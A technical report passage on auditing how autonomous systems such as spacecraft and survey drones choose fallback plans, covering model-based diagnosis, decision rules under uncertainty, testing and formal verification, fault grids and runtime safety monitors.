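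Livingstone later flew on another NASA satellite, Earth Observing-1. *Artificial Intelligence May Aid Space Mission Technical Glitches*, a Space.com article, reports that the team had run 14 of 15 planned failure scenarios by mid-October and that in one test the software correctly diagnosed a camera cover that had failed to open. By the team's own assessment, the software was performing "very well".

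### Choosing among software methods

Robertson and Williams applied the same approach to software in *Automatic Recovery from Software Failure*, the source of the rover test. In their Reactive Model-based Programming Language (RMPL), programmers describe the modes, constraints and probable failures of software services, much as Livingstone describes valves. Programmers also write several ways of doing each task, called *methods*, which are fallback plans in the sense used here.

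Suppose a program has to send a report. One method looks up the recipient's address on a name server, and another uses a stored address. If the name server fails, the software first tries to repair it or reconfigure the services around it. If that is impossible, the software removes the lookup method and any method that depends on it, then looks for alternatives, such as using the stored address. The chosen set of methods must be consistent and fit the time limits. The search also covers methods the program will need later, so the software can react to a failure before the program reaches the affected step. If a chosen method fails or takes too long, the software selects again.

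When several methods remain, the software starts the one with the best current rating. The rating is based on measured performance, and the stated aims are safety, timeliness and accuracy. The article gives no formula for trading one aim against another, so an auditor needs the weights from the program itself and the measurements the selector had at the time. Old measurements can distort the choice, because a method that performs badly for a while may no longer be selected and so produce no new measurements that could raise its rating.

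Auditors should test the removal step separately. They can mark one service at a time as permanently failed and compare the methods that disappear with a list of those that actually use that service. If a method stays when it should be removed, the model is missing a dependency. If a healthy method disappears, the selector has lost an option and may stop or replan unnecessarily. A healthy method can also disappear when the dependencies are right but the diagnosis identifies the wrong service as failed.

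Robertson and Williams treat an incorrect model as a bug like any other. They say that models are easier to read than code, which may be true for a single component. But they also say that software is harder to model than hardware because its parts interact in more ways, and more complex ones, and these interactions are hard to check by reading one description at a time.

### Checking the model itself

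Livingstone can only diagnose faults that its model allows, so the auditor's first task is to look for missing fault modes. On Deep Space 1, the model gave each thruster valve three modes: nominal, stuck closed and unknown. It had no mode for a valve stuck open. The three power buses, which distribute electricity, had only a nominal mode because the designers considered a bus failure too fatal and too unlikely to include. This was reasonable, but if a bus did fail, the software would have to attribute the failure to something else.

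The "unknown" mode covers faults that nobody anticipated. It places no constraints on the component, so it is consistent with any reading, and Livingstone can diagnose a failed part without identifying the fault. It is less useful for choosing a repair, because the model can't predict what the part will do next. The mode also needs a low prior, or Livingstone will rank it above specific faults that have known repairs.

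Designers can also put several faults in one mode on purpose. Bernard and colleagues explain that a switch may stick because its driver has failed or because too much current has welded it shut, and that one mode is enough if both faults look the same and need the same response. An auditor can take the hardware engineers' list of known failures, find the mode that covers each, and check whether every failure in that mode needs the same repair. If a driver can recover after a reset but a welded switch can't, the designers should split the mode.

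Priors are harder to check because a one-of-a-kind spacecraft has little failure history. The ranking of single faults depends only on the ratios between their priors, so doubling every prior leaves it unchanged. The auditor can therefore concentrate on pairs of faults that produce the same readings, especially a sensor and the device it measures. If designers underestimate how often the sensor fails, the software will tend to attribute bad readings to healthy hardware. Williams and Nayak also assumed that the probability of a failure does not depend on the system's current state. A valve that is more likely to stick when cold would therefore have the same failure probability in warm and cold conditions, and the ranking may be wrong in both.

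A model can also be out of date. Bernard and colleagues report that the qualitative models needed little adjustment, and that Livingstone's did not change for about a year and a half after April 1997. This is limited evidence that the models stayed accurate, because the team may not have heard about changes that affected them. For most of that time, the team was under mission instructions to keep contact with the flight engineers to a minimum. When regular communication resumed, the team had to adjust the interface between the executive and the flight software.

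The same report describes model validation as one of the team's biggest challenges. Different people had built parts of the models on unstated and sometimes conflicting assumptions, and a small change could have effects elsewhere. Knowledge of a single device, such as the camera, was spread among the teams for the planner, the executive and Livingstone. As the flight approached, the retesting required also discouraged corrections. A review board rejected 18 of 66 requested software changes, including six of the last ten. Sometimes the team left a model unchanged and made an operating rule to keep the spacecraft out of the situation where the model would be wrong.

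Such a rule can be a sensible compromise, but the auditor has to check it too. A repair may follow the model exactly and still be wrong because the spacecraft was in a situation that the rule should have prevented. The auditor also needs the data files that were on board. On Deep Space 1, the planner searched for its first plan differently than it had on the ground, which worried the team until they discovered that it was working correctly with a different file of asteroid targets.

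### Acting on an uncertain diagnosis

Even with a correct model, a selector can go wrong by treating the likeliest diagnosis as certain. Suppose a drone receives a reading that suggests one motor is vibrating too much. Only two single faults can explain it, and either would be certain to produce it: a faulty sensor, with a prior of 0.03, or a faulty motor, with a prior of 0.01. The probability of a sensor fault after the reading is

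$$\frac{0.03}{0.03 + 0.01} = 0.75$$

and the probability of a motor fault is 0.25. Continuing the flight costs 100 points if the motor is faulty and nothing if it is healthy. Landing costs 10 points in either case.

| | Sensor fault (0.75) | Motor fault (0.25) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Continue** | 0 | 100 | 25 |
| **Land** | 10 | 10 | 10 |

A selector that acts on the most likely diagnosis will keep the drone flying, because continuing does no harm if the sensor is at fault. If the policy is to minimize expected loss, the drone should land. The selector ranks the diagnoses correctly but errs by acting only on the top one. Three times out of four, a drone that continues will finish its flight with a healthy motor, so an auditor judging by outcomes would usually approve the wrong choice.

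The auditor does not need exact priors to reach this verdict. Landing has the lower expected penalty whenever the probability of a motor fault is above 10%, which with this sensor requires a motor prior above about 0.0033. If engineers can't agree whether the prior is 0.005 or 0.02, landing is still the better choice at either value. The auditor can test the penalties in the same way. With the original priors, continuing becomes the better choice only if the penalty for flying with a faulty motor is less than 40 points.

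Under Livingstone's rule for repairs, the agent would also land if the goal were never to fly on a faulty motor, since landing achieves that under both diagnoses. If the penalty for flying with a faulty motor were only 20 points, however, the expected penalty for continuing would be 5. The agent would then continue under the rule that minimizes expected penalty, but would still land under Livingstone's rule. The policy has to specify which rule applies before the auditor can call either choice wrong.

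Livingstone's rule protects only against the diagnoses the program has kept. In one set of tests on electronic circuits, Williams and Nayak stopped the search after ten diagnoses, or when the next one was 100 times less likely than the best. Such a limit saves time, but it ignores how serious the discarded fault would be. Suppose the motor fault has a prior of only 0.0002, which makes it 150 times less likely than the sensor fault, but flying with it carries a penalty of 2,000 points. Its probability after the reading is about 0.7%, so the expected penalty for continuing is about 13 points, more than the 10 for landing. A selector with that limit would discard the motor fault and continue. To catch this, the auditor can rerun the diagnosis with a much looser limit and see whether any restored diagnosis changes the choice.

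The list of actions may also be incomplete. Suppose the drone could hover and vary the motor's speed for a few seconds, at a loss of 2 points, and this showed for certain which part was faulty. It would then continue if the sensor was at fault and land if the motor was. The expected loss from testing first is $2 + 0.25 \times 10 = 4.5$ points, which is lower than for continuing or landing immediately. If the designers never gave the drone this option, its absence isn't a selector error, but the auditor should report it.

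This also suggests how to define a vague term in the survey drone's policy, which tells the drone to hover and hand over when the cause of the jumping readings is "unclear". The operator could define the cause as unclear whenever no action is allowed under every diagnosis above a stated probability, such as 5%. When the landing pad and the backup camera are both usable, a broken receiver requires the drone to divert to the pad, while a jammed one allows it to continue on the camera or return to base if that is usable. No action is allowed under both diagnoses, so if both are above 5%, the drone should hover even when one is much more likely than the other.

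## Testing and proving the selection rule before deployment

Even if the policy is clear and the model is sound, the selector's program may not follow them. The most direct check would be to run the program through every possible situation, but when the failure of one fallback plan leads to the choice of another, the number of possible runs grows too fast to test them all.

### Counting the possible runs

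*On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems* (Winikoff and Cranefield, 2014) calculates this growth for belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents. Such an agent has beliefs about its situation, desires (its long-term goals) and intentions (the goals it is currently pursuing). Programmers write several plans for each goal, each with an applicability condition. In one of the paper's examples, an agent has to get home. It can take the train if it believes one is due, cycle if it has a bicycle and it isn't raining, or take the bus at any time. If the train is delayed, that plan fails, and the agent picks an untried plan whose condition now holds.

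Suppose a goal has three plans, each consisting of one action that can succeed or fail. The agent may try the plans in any order and stops at the first success. It can succeed immediately in 3 ways, after one failure in 3 × 2 = 6 ways, and after two failures in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways, which makes 15 successful runs. The goal fails only if all three plans fail, and this can happen in 6 different orders. In general, if each of $j$ plans can succeed in $s$ ways and fail in $f$ ways, the goal has $S$ successful and $F$ failed runs:

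$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{j} \frac{j!}{(j-i)!}\, f^{\,i-1} s \qquad\qquad F = j!\, f^{\,j}$$

Here $i$ is the number of plans that the agent tries before the goal succeeds.

Now suppose a larger plan consists of two such goals, one after the other. Both have to succeed, which can happen in 15 × 15 = 225 ways. The plan can fail at the first goal in 6 ways, or complete the first and fail at the second in 15 × 6 = 90 ways, so it has 96 failed runs. Finally, suppose a top-level goal has three of these larger plans. Putting $s = 225$ and $f = 96$ into the formulas gives:

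$$S = 3 \times 225 + 6 \times 96 \times 225 + 6 \times 96^2 \times 225 = 12{,}571{,}875$$

$$F = 6 \times 96^3 = 5{,}308{,}416$$

The agent has only 18 actions but almost 17.9 million possible runs. If it gave up whenever a plan failed, it would have 63.

Much of this growth comes from the freedom to try plans in any order. With a fixed priority list and plans that always stay applicable, the same 18 actions produce only 253 runs. Winikoff and Cranefield allow every order because conditions change during a run. For example, the agent may try the train, then the bus, then the bicycle because the rain has stopped. A selector with a fixed list can therefore still produce many orders.

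The calculation relies on simplifications that the researchers call unrealistic. It assumes that every goal has the same number of plans, every branch has the same depth, and the agent always has an applicable plan until it has tried them all. The last assumption makes the count too low, because a real goal can also fail when none of the remaining plans applies. The worked example also gives a small count because its larger plans contain no actions of their own. With one action before, between and after the two goals, each of these plans could fail in 337 ways instead of 96.

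To check the analysis against real software, Winikoff and Cranefield built two small examples in JACK, an industrial platform for BDI agents, and forced JACK through every possible decision. It produced the 6 and 162 runs they had predicted. They also analysed a business process at the carmaker Daimler with 57 goals. The process had 294,912 successful runs without failure handling and between about $10^{12}$ and $3 \times 10^{20}$ with it, depending on whether they assumed one action or four in each lowest-level plan.

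Random testing doesn't solve the problem because many of the runs are extremely unlikely. If each action in the worked example fails 5% of the time, independently of the others, the top-level goal fails about 16 times in a trillion. Testers would almost never see the agent run out of plans, which is when the policy on stopping matters most. Testing every run with at most two failed actions would be feasible, since the example has only 351 of these. However, these tests wouldn't show how the agent chooses another larger plan after one fails, because a larger plan fails only after three actions have failed.

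Winikoff (2017), in *BDI Agent Testability Revisited*, tried a weaker standard called branch coverage, which requires the tests to take every branch of the program at least once. An agent with 62 actions had more than 24 trillion possible runs but needed only 141 tests to meet this standard. The most that any of the four agents he examined needed was 10,777. These numbers are manageable, but Winikoff notes that testers generally regard branch coverage as a minimum. Tests that cover every branch can still miss errors that depend on what the agent has already tried. For example, a drone might divert correctly when the pad is its first choice but wrongly after an abandoned return flight has used most of its battery.

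### Proving what the selector will choose

Winikoff and Cranefield suggest supplementing tests with formal methods, which prove properties of a program mathematically. One such method is *model checking*, in which a tool explores every state that a program, or a simplified model of it, can reach. If a state violates a stated property, the tool reports the steps that led there. Model checking can cover many runs at once instead of testing them one by one. They thought the method promising but judged in 2014 that it still worked only for quite small agent programs.

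In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013) keep the problem small by checking the decision-making part separately from the controllers that steer the vehicle. They first list everything the agent's sensors could report. The model checker then tries every combination of these reports, including combinations that may never occur. This creates many states, but the researchers do not have to model how the world behaves.

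The usual way to state a safety property is $\square \neg \text{bad}$, which means that nothing bad ever happens. Proving this requires a model of the world, whose assumptions may be hidden deep in the code. Dennis and colleagues instead prove

$$\square B \neg \text{bad}$$

where $B$ stands for what the agent believes. The formula means that the agent always believes that nothing bad is happening. They treat progress in the same way, and prove that the agent will eventually believe it has reached a good state, not that it will actually reach one. In their view, the most important thing to establish is that the agent never deliberately chooses something it believes to be unsafe. This also makes it possible to compare the agent with a human operator who has the same information.

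A proof of this kind covers the choice but not the beliefs behind it. Suppose a model checker proves that the survey drone always chooses the best option given its beliefs. If dirt on the camera lens makes an occupied landing pad look free, the drone will divert to the pad, and the proof will still be valid. To conclude that nothing bad will happen, the auditor also needs

$$\square (B \neg \text{bad} \rightarrow \neg \text{bad})$$

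which means that whenever the agent believes nothing bad is happening, it is right. Evidence for that has to come from tests of the sensors and the diagnosis. Dennis and colleagues are explicit that their guarantees apply to the system's decisions and not to their effects. In work on certifying unmanned aircraft, Fisher and others combine model checking with flight simulation, which can test some of the physical assumptions that such a proof leaves open.

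The auditor should also check exactly which property the model checker proved. Dennis and colleagues paraphrase their formula as the agent never believing that something bad happens, which is weaker than the agent believing that nothing bad is happening. The difference matters when information is missing. If the drone has no picture of the pad, it believes neither that the pad is free nor that it is occupied. It could then divert there under a rule against diverting to a pad it believes is occupied, but not under a rule that it must believe the pad is free.

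### Searching fault scenarios with Livingstone PathFinder

In a simulation, testers can check whether a system has diagnosed a fault correctly because they know which fault they introduced. *Simulation-Based Verification of Livingstone Applications*, by Lindsey and Pecheur, describes Livingstone PathFinder, a tool that does this by running the real Livingstone diagnosis program against a simulated spacecraft.

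The tester writes a scenario listing commands and possible faults. The tool sends the commands to both the simulator and Livingstone, but sends the faults only to the simulator. After each step, it compares Livingstone's diagnosis with the simulator's actual state. At the end of a run, it restores the state it saved at an earlier branching point and tries another possibility from there. For example, a scenario with three commands in a fixed order and one of two faults at any point has eight possible runs, and the tool can execute them all.

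The results depend on what the tester counts as an error. The strictest setting requires the most likely diagnosis to match the simulator, so it reports an error even if the correct diagnosis is second on the list. A more lenient setting accepts a match anywhere on the list. This still produced too many irrelevant reports, because a fault in a component that the spacecraft isn't using may have no visible effect. The most useful setting reported an error only when every diagnosis on the list included a fault that had not happened. A diagnosis of "no fault" always passes under this setting, so missed faults need a separate test.

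Lindsey and Pecheur applied the tool to a model of part of the propulsion system of the X-34, a NASA space vehicle. The application team had written one normal scenario and 29 failure scenarios. These covered 88 states and, on the most useful setting, revealed no errors. The researchers also ran a much larger scenario, cut down from one the tool had generated automatically. It covered more than 10,000 states and revealed five errors.

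In one of the five, the simulator received a command to close a helium valve, but the valve stuck open. Livingstone detected a problem and listed five possible explanations. Four were faults in the switch that reports the valve's position, and the fifth was an unknown fault in the valve. A selector that accepted the most likely explanation might ignore the reading while helium continued to flow into a propellant tank. Lindsey and Pecheur had not yet found out why Livingstone produced this list, but they suspected the fault rankings, the search limits or the Livingstone program itself.

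At this stage, the tool's simulator used the same model as Livingstone, which was a serious limitation. If the model lacked a fault mode, the simulator could not produce that fault, so the test could not reveal the omission. The researchers defended this arrangement as a way to test the diagnosis program with few resources, on the assumption that its model is perfect. They planned to connect more realistic simulators, which would be slower and might be unable to return to an earlier state. The tool also tested only the diagnosis and not the choice of repair, although they were working on an extension to include repair.

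### Formal analysis of the Remote Agent

A selector can also fail because it never runs. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes a mistake of this kind in the Remote Agent's executive. They found it in one part of the program two years before the same mistake stopped another part in space.

In 1997, the researchers used SPIN, a model checker, to check a simplified model of the part of the executive that tracks the conditions each task needs. If a task needs a camera on, for example, and the camera unexpectedly turns off, a background process has to interrupt the task and start a recovery. The researchers found five errors. Three could prevent tasks from being notified that a condition had failed, one could leave a condition locked after a task had ended, and one only wasted time. The programmers acknowledged that testing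 would probably not have found these errors.

In one of the three errors, the background process missed any change that occurred in the very short interval between checking for changes and going to sleep. It slept through the signal, so no recovery began despite a real trigger. The researchers recommended preventing other processes from interrupting during that interval.

The deadlock that stopped the Remote Agent on 18 May 1999 had the same cause in a different part of the executive. Programmers wrote that part after the 1997 analysis, so the analysis did not cover it. Ground tests missed the error because it depended on unlikely timing. A model checker tries every possible order of events instead of leaving the timing to chance, as tests do.

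After the failure, Havelund and colleagues tested whether their methods could have found the error. They received the program on a Friday without being told where the fault was. One group read the code and extracted about 700 suspicious lines. A second group built a model from those lines, and by Sunday morning the Java PathFinder tool had found the deadlock. However, they already knew that the fault involved communication between two processes, and members of both groups recognized the pattern from 1997. The exercise shows that model checking can quickly confirm a suspicion, but it doesn't show that the method would have found the error without help.

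Formal analysis also took a lot of work in 1997. The researchers needed about 12 person-weeks to turn the program into a model and another week to check it, although each automatic search took at most 20 seconds. They simplified the program by hand and did not prove that the model preserved the program's errors. They could confirm the errors they found by looking at the original code, but finding none would not have shown that the code was correct. An auditor who receives a proof based on such a model should therefore ask which parts and version of the program it covers, and what the model leaves out. When the analysis finds an error, programmers should also search the rest of the code for the same pattern.

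### Building a fault grid

Testers can often check every version of a single decision, even though testing every sequence is impractical. The survey drone's policy depends on a diagnosis with three values (jammed, broken or unclear) and seven yes-or-no facts: whether the drone can hover steadily with battery to spare, whether its 60 seconds of hovering are over, whether the camera, the pad and the return flight are usable, whether the ground below is clear, and whether the motors and height control work. This makes $3 \times 2^7 = 384$ combinations, and a computer can run the selector on all of them in moments.

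The same exercise tests the policy. The last row of the drone's table was supposed to leave at least one permitted plan whenever the motors and height control work, but it fails in seven of the 384 combinations. In one of them, the receiver is broken, the camera is usable, the pad is occupied, the battery is too low to return, and there are people below. The policy permits continuing on the camera only if the receiver is jammed. The last row applies only if no plan is usable, and the camera plan is usable, so the drone has no permitted plan. The operator can fix this by making the last row apply whenever none of the rows above it does.

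The tester needs a smaller selection of situations for tests in a simulator or in flight. A *fault grid* lists situations down the side and options across the top, and the tester fills it in from the policy before running any tests. This grid uses the corrected policy.

| Injected situation | Continue on camera | Return | Divert to pad | Land | Hover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver jammed, every plan usable | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
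| Receiver broken, every plan usable | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Receiver broken, pad occupied | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Receiver broken, pad occupied, battery too low to return | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Receiver broken, only the camera plan usable | No | No | No | Yes, on the clearest ground | No |
| Cause unclear, steady hover possible with battery to spare | No | No | No | No | Yes |

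Every option should have at least one situation that allows it and one that forbids it. Otherwise, a selector that always lands or never lands could pass. Changing one fact at a time helps isolate errors. If the drone chooses correctly with a broken receiver and a free pad but incorrectly when the pad is occupied, the tester knows which condition to investigate. For conditions with a numerical limit, such as remaining battery, the grid should include cases just above and just below it.

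The tester should introduce each situation twice, once by setting the drone's beliefs directly, which tests only the selection rule, and once by disturbing the receiver's signal, which tests the trigger, the diagnosis and the rule together. If the drone passes the first test but fails the second, the problem is probably in the trigger or the diagnosis.

A test that injects a fault also has to resemble the conditions that would cause the fault in real use. Amazon's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* illustrates this with a program that requests memory and switches to a fallback method if the request fails. A tester can easily make the request fail, but in real use it usually fails because the machine has almost run out of memory, which may also affect the fallback method. A drone test has the same weakness if the tester declares the battery low while it is fully charged, because the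 motors will still deliver full power during the fallback.

Next, the tester makes the chosen plan fail. For example, a vehicle could drive onto the pad while the drone is approaching. The selector should choose again from the plans that are now usable, and it has to keep a record of those it has tried. Winikoff and Cranefield point out that an agent without such a record can choose the same failed plan forever. The tester should also introduce a second fault while the drone is responding to the first.

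The last tests remove the options one by one until no fallback plan is usable. The survey drone should then land on the clearest ground in view, while another system might have to stop and call a person. The tester should measure how long the selector takes, because one that keeps searching when no usable plan exists may run out of time to stop safely. A selector that uses a language model can respond differently to the same situation, so the tester should repeat each test many times.

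### How little a clean record proves about a rare option

Suppose a selector makes no wrong choices in 3,000 simulated flights. If the flights are independent and each has a probability $p$ of a wrong choice, the probability of $n$ clean flights in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 3,000 flights, the bound is about 0.1%. But if the drone landed at once in only 15 of those flights, the evidence about that option comes from 15 trials, and the upper bound on its error rate is about 18%. An excellent overall record is therefore compatible with a selector that is wrong almost one time in five when it chooses to land at once. If one of the 15 landings had been wrong, the bound would have been about 28%.

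To bring the bound for landing at once below 1%, the tester needs 299 uses of that option without an error. The drone landed at once in one flight out of 200, so this would take about 60,000 ordinary flights. By injecting the right faults, the tester can do it in 299 flights. This is the main reason to build a fault grid instead of waiting for faults to occur. The report should give the number of trials and the bound for each option separately, since a single overall figure mainly reflects the options the drone uses most often.

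The calculation depends on independent trials. If the selector is deterministic and the tester repeats the same scenario 299 times, the repeats provide no more evidence than one trial. The scenarios have to differ in ways that could affect the choice, such as the wind, the battery level or when the fault occurs. The bound also applies only to the mixture of situations the tester sampled. If the real drone has to land more often at dusk, when its camera captures less detail, its error rate may exceed the bound.

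### The case against fallbacks

Rarely used plans are so difficult to test that designers might do better without them. Amazon takes this position and says it almost never uses fallbacks in its distributed systems, which are services that run across many machines. It argues that engineers can't easily reproduce the conditions in which a fallback runs, and that a bug can stay hidden for years, until the people who wrote the fallback have forgotten how it works. It adds that a fallback is usually worse than the normal method and takes over when the system is already in trouble.

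Amazon's main example is an outage in about 2001. Its website had started to show delivery times for every product, and each web server kept a copy of this information in a local cache because the main database could not handle so many requests. If a cache failed, the server queried the database directly. This worked for months, until all the caches failed at around the same time and the queries from every server locked up the database. The whole website went down, and so did Amazon's warehouses around the world, which used the same database. Without the fallback, customers would only have been unable to see delivery times.

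Instead of fallbacks, Amazon recommends making the normal method more reliable or letting the program that made the request handle the failure. It also sends services information in advance so that they don't have to request it at a critical moment. For example, its servers receive security credentials that stay valid for many hours, so they can keep working if the delivery system fails.

Amazon uses "fallback" more narrowly than the other sections of this report, to mean a different way of achieving the same result, which excludes retrying the same action or stopping. Its objection therefore applies most strongly to plans such as continuing the survey on a backup camera. It is less relevant to an emergency landing, because a drone in the air can't just report an error and leave the problem to someone else. Amazon usually advises letting a program crash when it runs out of memory, and even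 that is a decision to stop that designers can make in advance and auditors can check.

Winikoff and Cranefield considered disabling failure handling to make agents easier to test, but rejected the idea because agents would lose their ability to recover. In one of their examples, each action had a 5% chance of failing. The agent failed to reach its goal 72% of the time without failure handling and 0.81% with it. Winikoff later found that removing failure handling did not greatly reduce the number of tests needed to cover every branch, which also weakens the case for disabling it.

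However, those failure rates assume that actions fail independently. They did not in Amazon's outage, where the caches failed together and the fallback then overloaded the database. An auditor should therefore ask whether the event that disables the normal plan could also disable the fallback, and what would happen if many systems used the same fallback at once. Suppose jamming affects several survey drones at dusk, when it is too dark for their cameras. Each drone may see that the same landing pad is free and divert to it, a problem that no test with a single drone would reveal.

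Amazon accepts that some systems need a fallback and advises engineers to use it as often as possible in normal operation. The survey drone could calculate its position from the camera on every flight and compare the result with the reading from a healthy satellite receiver. The operator could also end some ordinary flights at the landing pad instead of the base. These flights would show whether the plans work, but the operator would still have to inject faults to find out whether the selector chooses them at the right time. Some fallbacks can't be practised on the system that will use them. A spacecraft's pyro valve changes state only once, so engineers have to test identical valves on the ground and rehearse the decision to fire in simulation.

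## Checking the chosen plan before and while it runs

Tests before deployment don't cover every situation, and a plan that was right when the selector chose it can be wrong a minute later. Designers can therefore add a gate, which checks the chosen plan before it takes effect, and a plan monitor, which keeps checking it while it runs.

Suppose the survey drone's selector chooses to return to base. A gate could check that the policy permits a return, that the battery and navigation meet the applicability conditions, and that the route stays inside the area the operator approved. The approved area is an obligation because it applies to any replacement route as well as the original survey route. The gate doesn't have to decide whether returning is the best option. If it ranked the options, it would be a second selector that also needed auditing.

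The designers also have to decide what the agent does after a plan is rejected. In *Towards Agentic Robots*, Qin and colleagues describe a system that checks a proposed route for obstacles and explains any rejection so that the planner can revise the route. But a drone's battery limits how long it can keep revising, so it needs a default plan that can run without further approval. Someone must show in advance that this default works from wherever the drone might be.

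### A complex controller and a simple one

Lui Sha addressed this problem in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. His Simplex architecture has a complex controller that performs well but nobody can fully verify, a simple controller that engineers trust, and a switch that hands control to the simple one when necessary.

In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the idea with two sorting programs, one slow but verified and the other fast but unverified. The system lets the fast program rearrange the items in a list but not add, delete or change any. It then checks that the result is in order, which takes little time. If the fast program gives a wrong answer or takes too long, the slow one sorts the list, so the output is always correct whatever the fast program does.

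A flight command is harder to check than a sorted list, because there may be no way to tell in advance whether it is correct. The switch can still check whether the trusted controller could recover from the result. Sha's rule is to reject any command that might make the system unstable and accept all others. An auditor should therefore take a pass to mean only that the system can still recover if the choice turns out to be bad.

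To state the rule formally, let $R$ be the *recoverable region*, meaning all the states from which the trusted controller can keep the system safe from then on. Let $X$ be the states that the system may be in now, allowing for sensor error, and $u$ the command that the complex controller proposes. $\text{Post}(X, u)$ contains every state that the system could reach before the switch can next hand over control. The switch accepts the command only if

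$$\text{Post}(X, u) \subseteq R$$

and otherwise it hands over immediately. If the system starts in $R$, every accepted command leaves it in $R$ at the next check. When a command eventually fails the test, the trusted controller can therefore still take over.

For example, suppose a drone is descending at 8 metres per second and its trusted controller needs 8 metres to stop the descent. The switch checks every half second, during which the drone falls 4 metres. At 14 metres, the switch can let the descent continue, because the drone will be at 10 metres at the next check and can still stop. At 10 metres, the switch has to hand control to the trusted controller, because by the next check the drone would be at 6 metres, too low to stop in time.

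Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a real example. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, while its secondary controller is based on the control laws of the older 747, which had been in use for over 25 years. While the normal controller is in use, the aircraft should stay within conditions the secondary controller can handle.

Sha also says engineers must verify that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple component, that the simple component runs on time, and that it works correctly despite every fault they have assumed possible. *AI Sandboxes* (2026) notes that such monitors also depend on assumptions about how the vehicle moves, what it can sense and which controls the monitor can override. If ice on the propellers doubles the drone's stopping distance, the region $R$ that engineers calculated for a dry day is wrong, and the switch will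 act too late.

### Several backups instead of one

The survey drone has several fallback plans, and each has its own recoverable region $R_i$. It might seem enough for every possible state to lie in at least one of these regions. But suppose the drone knows that either its battery is weak or the landing pad is occupied, and can't tell which. If the battery is weak, it can reach only the pad. If the pad is occupied, it can only return to base. Some plan works in each case, but no plan works in both. The condition for several backups is therefore that a single plan covers all the possible states:

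$$\text{there is a plan } i \text{ such that } \text{Post}(X, u) \subseteq R_i$$

Livingstone's rule for repairs has the same form. A designer can relax the condition if the drone is certain to learn which case is true, for instance by turning its camera towards the pad, while it can still use either plan. The auditor then has to check that the drone will learn this in time.

### What the aviation standard requires

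ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021), which ASTM lists as active, turns this architecture into requirements for drones and other aircraft. A safety monitor watches the unverified function, the aircraft's behaviour or both. When a measurement crosses a trigger threshold, the monitor selects a *recovery function*, which corresponds to a fallback plan, and a switch gives that function control. The threshold lies inside the limits that the aircraft must never exceed, which leaves room for the recovery, and the system has failed if the aircraft exceeds those limits.

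If a design has several recovery functions, the monitor must have a priority scheme for choosing among those that work and apply, and be able to switch between them. The standard suggests choosing the lowest-risk function but does not require it. Exactly one function may control the output at any time.

ASTM also requires designers to calculate where the system offers protection. Let $D_{RF_i}$ be the conditions under which recovery function $i$ has been shown to work, and $D_{M_j}$ the conditions under which monitor $j$ has been shown to detect misbehaviour. The protected conditions are

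$$D_{RTA} = \Big(\bigcup_i D_{RF_i}\Big) \cap \Big(\bigcup_j D_{M_j}\Big)$$

so at least one recovery function and at least one monitor must cover each condition. The formula does not guarantee that they match. A battery monitor and a plan for lost navigation could both cover the same stretch of a flight, although the battery monitor would never trigger that plan. Nor does the formula guarantee that the priority scheme will pick the recovery function that works there. An auditor should test these matches directly, using a fault grid.

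F3269 requires ("shall") designers to quantify every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. It only recommends ("should") that they set an acceptable rate of false alarms and prevent frequent switching, and it gives no number for either. An auditor therefore can't infer from a claim of compliance how often the system raises false alarms.

In this architecture, a person can be either the unverified function or the recovery function. In the standard's example, a system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground, the pilot is the unverified function. An autopilot takes over when impact is imminent and returns control once the aircraft's path is clear of nearby terrain. The U.S. Air Force has such a system on its F-16s. A recovery function must be able to act as soon as the monitor selects it. The survey drone's operator may not be watching, so handing over to the operator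 can't serve as the recovery on its own. Hovering has to keep the drone safe until the operator replies or the 60 seconds run out.

### When each option expires

Adhikary and Dey (2026) point out in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* that existing methods for designing backup controllers do not consider a real-time deadline for correcting the system's course. Such deadlines are simple to calculate when they depend only on energy.

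Suppose the survey drone has 20 minutes of energy left and must land with 2 minutes in reserve. Returning takes 6 minutes, diverting to the pad takes 3, and landing at once takes 1. For now, assume that the drone stays in one small area, so these times don't change. If $E$ is the energy left, $r$ the reserve and $d_i$ the time that plan $i$ takes, all in minutes, the drone must start the plan by

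$$t_i = E - r - d_i$$

If the drone needs 30 seconds to detect a fault, it can use a plan only for faults that occur at least 30 seconds before this deadline. The times below are in minutes and seconds from now.

| Fallback plan | Latest start | Latest fault it can respond to |
|---|---|---|
| Return to base | 12:00 | 11:30 |
| Divert to the pad | 15:00 | 14:30 |
| Land at once | 17:00 | 16:30 |

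Suppose the receiver breaks at 11:40 while the pad is occupied. The policy requires the drone to return if a return is usable, and at 11:40 it is. The drone doesn't detect the fault until 12:10, when returning would use part of the reserve, so it lands in a field instead. The selector chose correctly, because returning was no longer an option when it ran. An auditor who compared the choice with the situation at 11:40 would blame the selection rule for a problem caused by slow detection.

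Waiting has the same effect. If the cause is unclear, the policy has the drone hover for up to 60 seconds, so the total delay can reach 90 seconds. With that delay, the drone can be relied on to return only if the fault occurs by 10:30. The operator has to decide whether the chance of a reply justifies waiting up to a minute.

The deadlines come much sooner if the drone is flying away from its base. If it flies out and back at the same speed, every minute outbound uses a minute of energy and adds a minute to the return. After $t$ minutes, it has $18 - t$ minutes of usable energy and needs $6 + t$ to return, so it must turn back by minute 6 instead of minute 12. A 30-second detection delay then reduces the margin by one minute.

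An auditor should also check whether the first fallback leaves time for another. Suppose the base and the pad lie in opposite directions from the drone, and flying from the pad to the base takes 9 minutes. A drone that diverts, finds the pad blocked and returns to base needs 12 minutes in all. It has to divert by minute 6 to keep the return available as a second fallback. A drone that diverts at minute 14 meets the deadline in the table but will have to land in a field if the pad is blocked.

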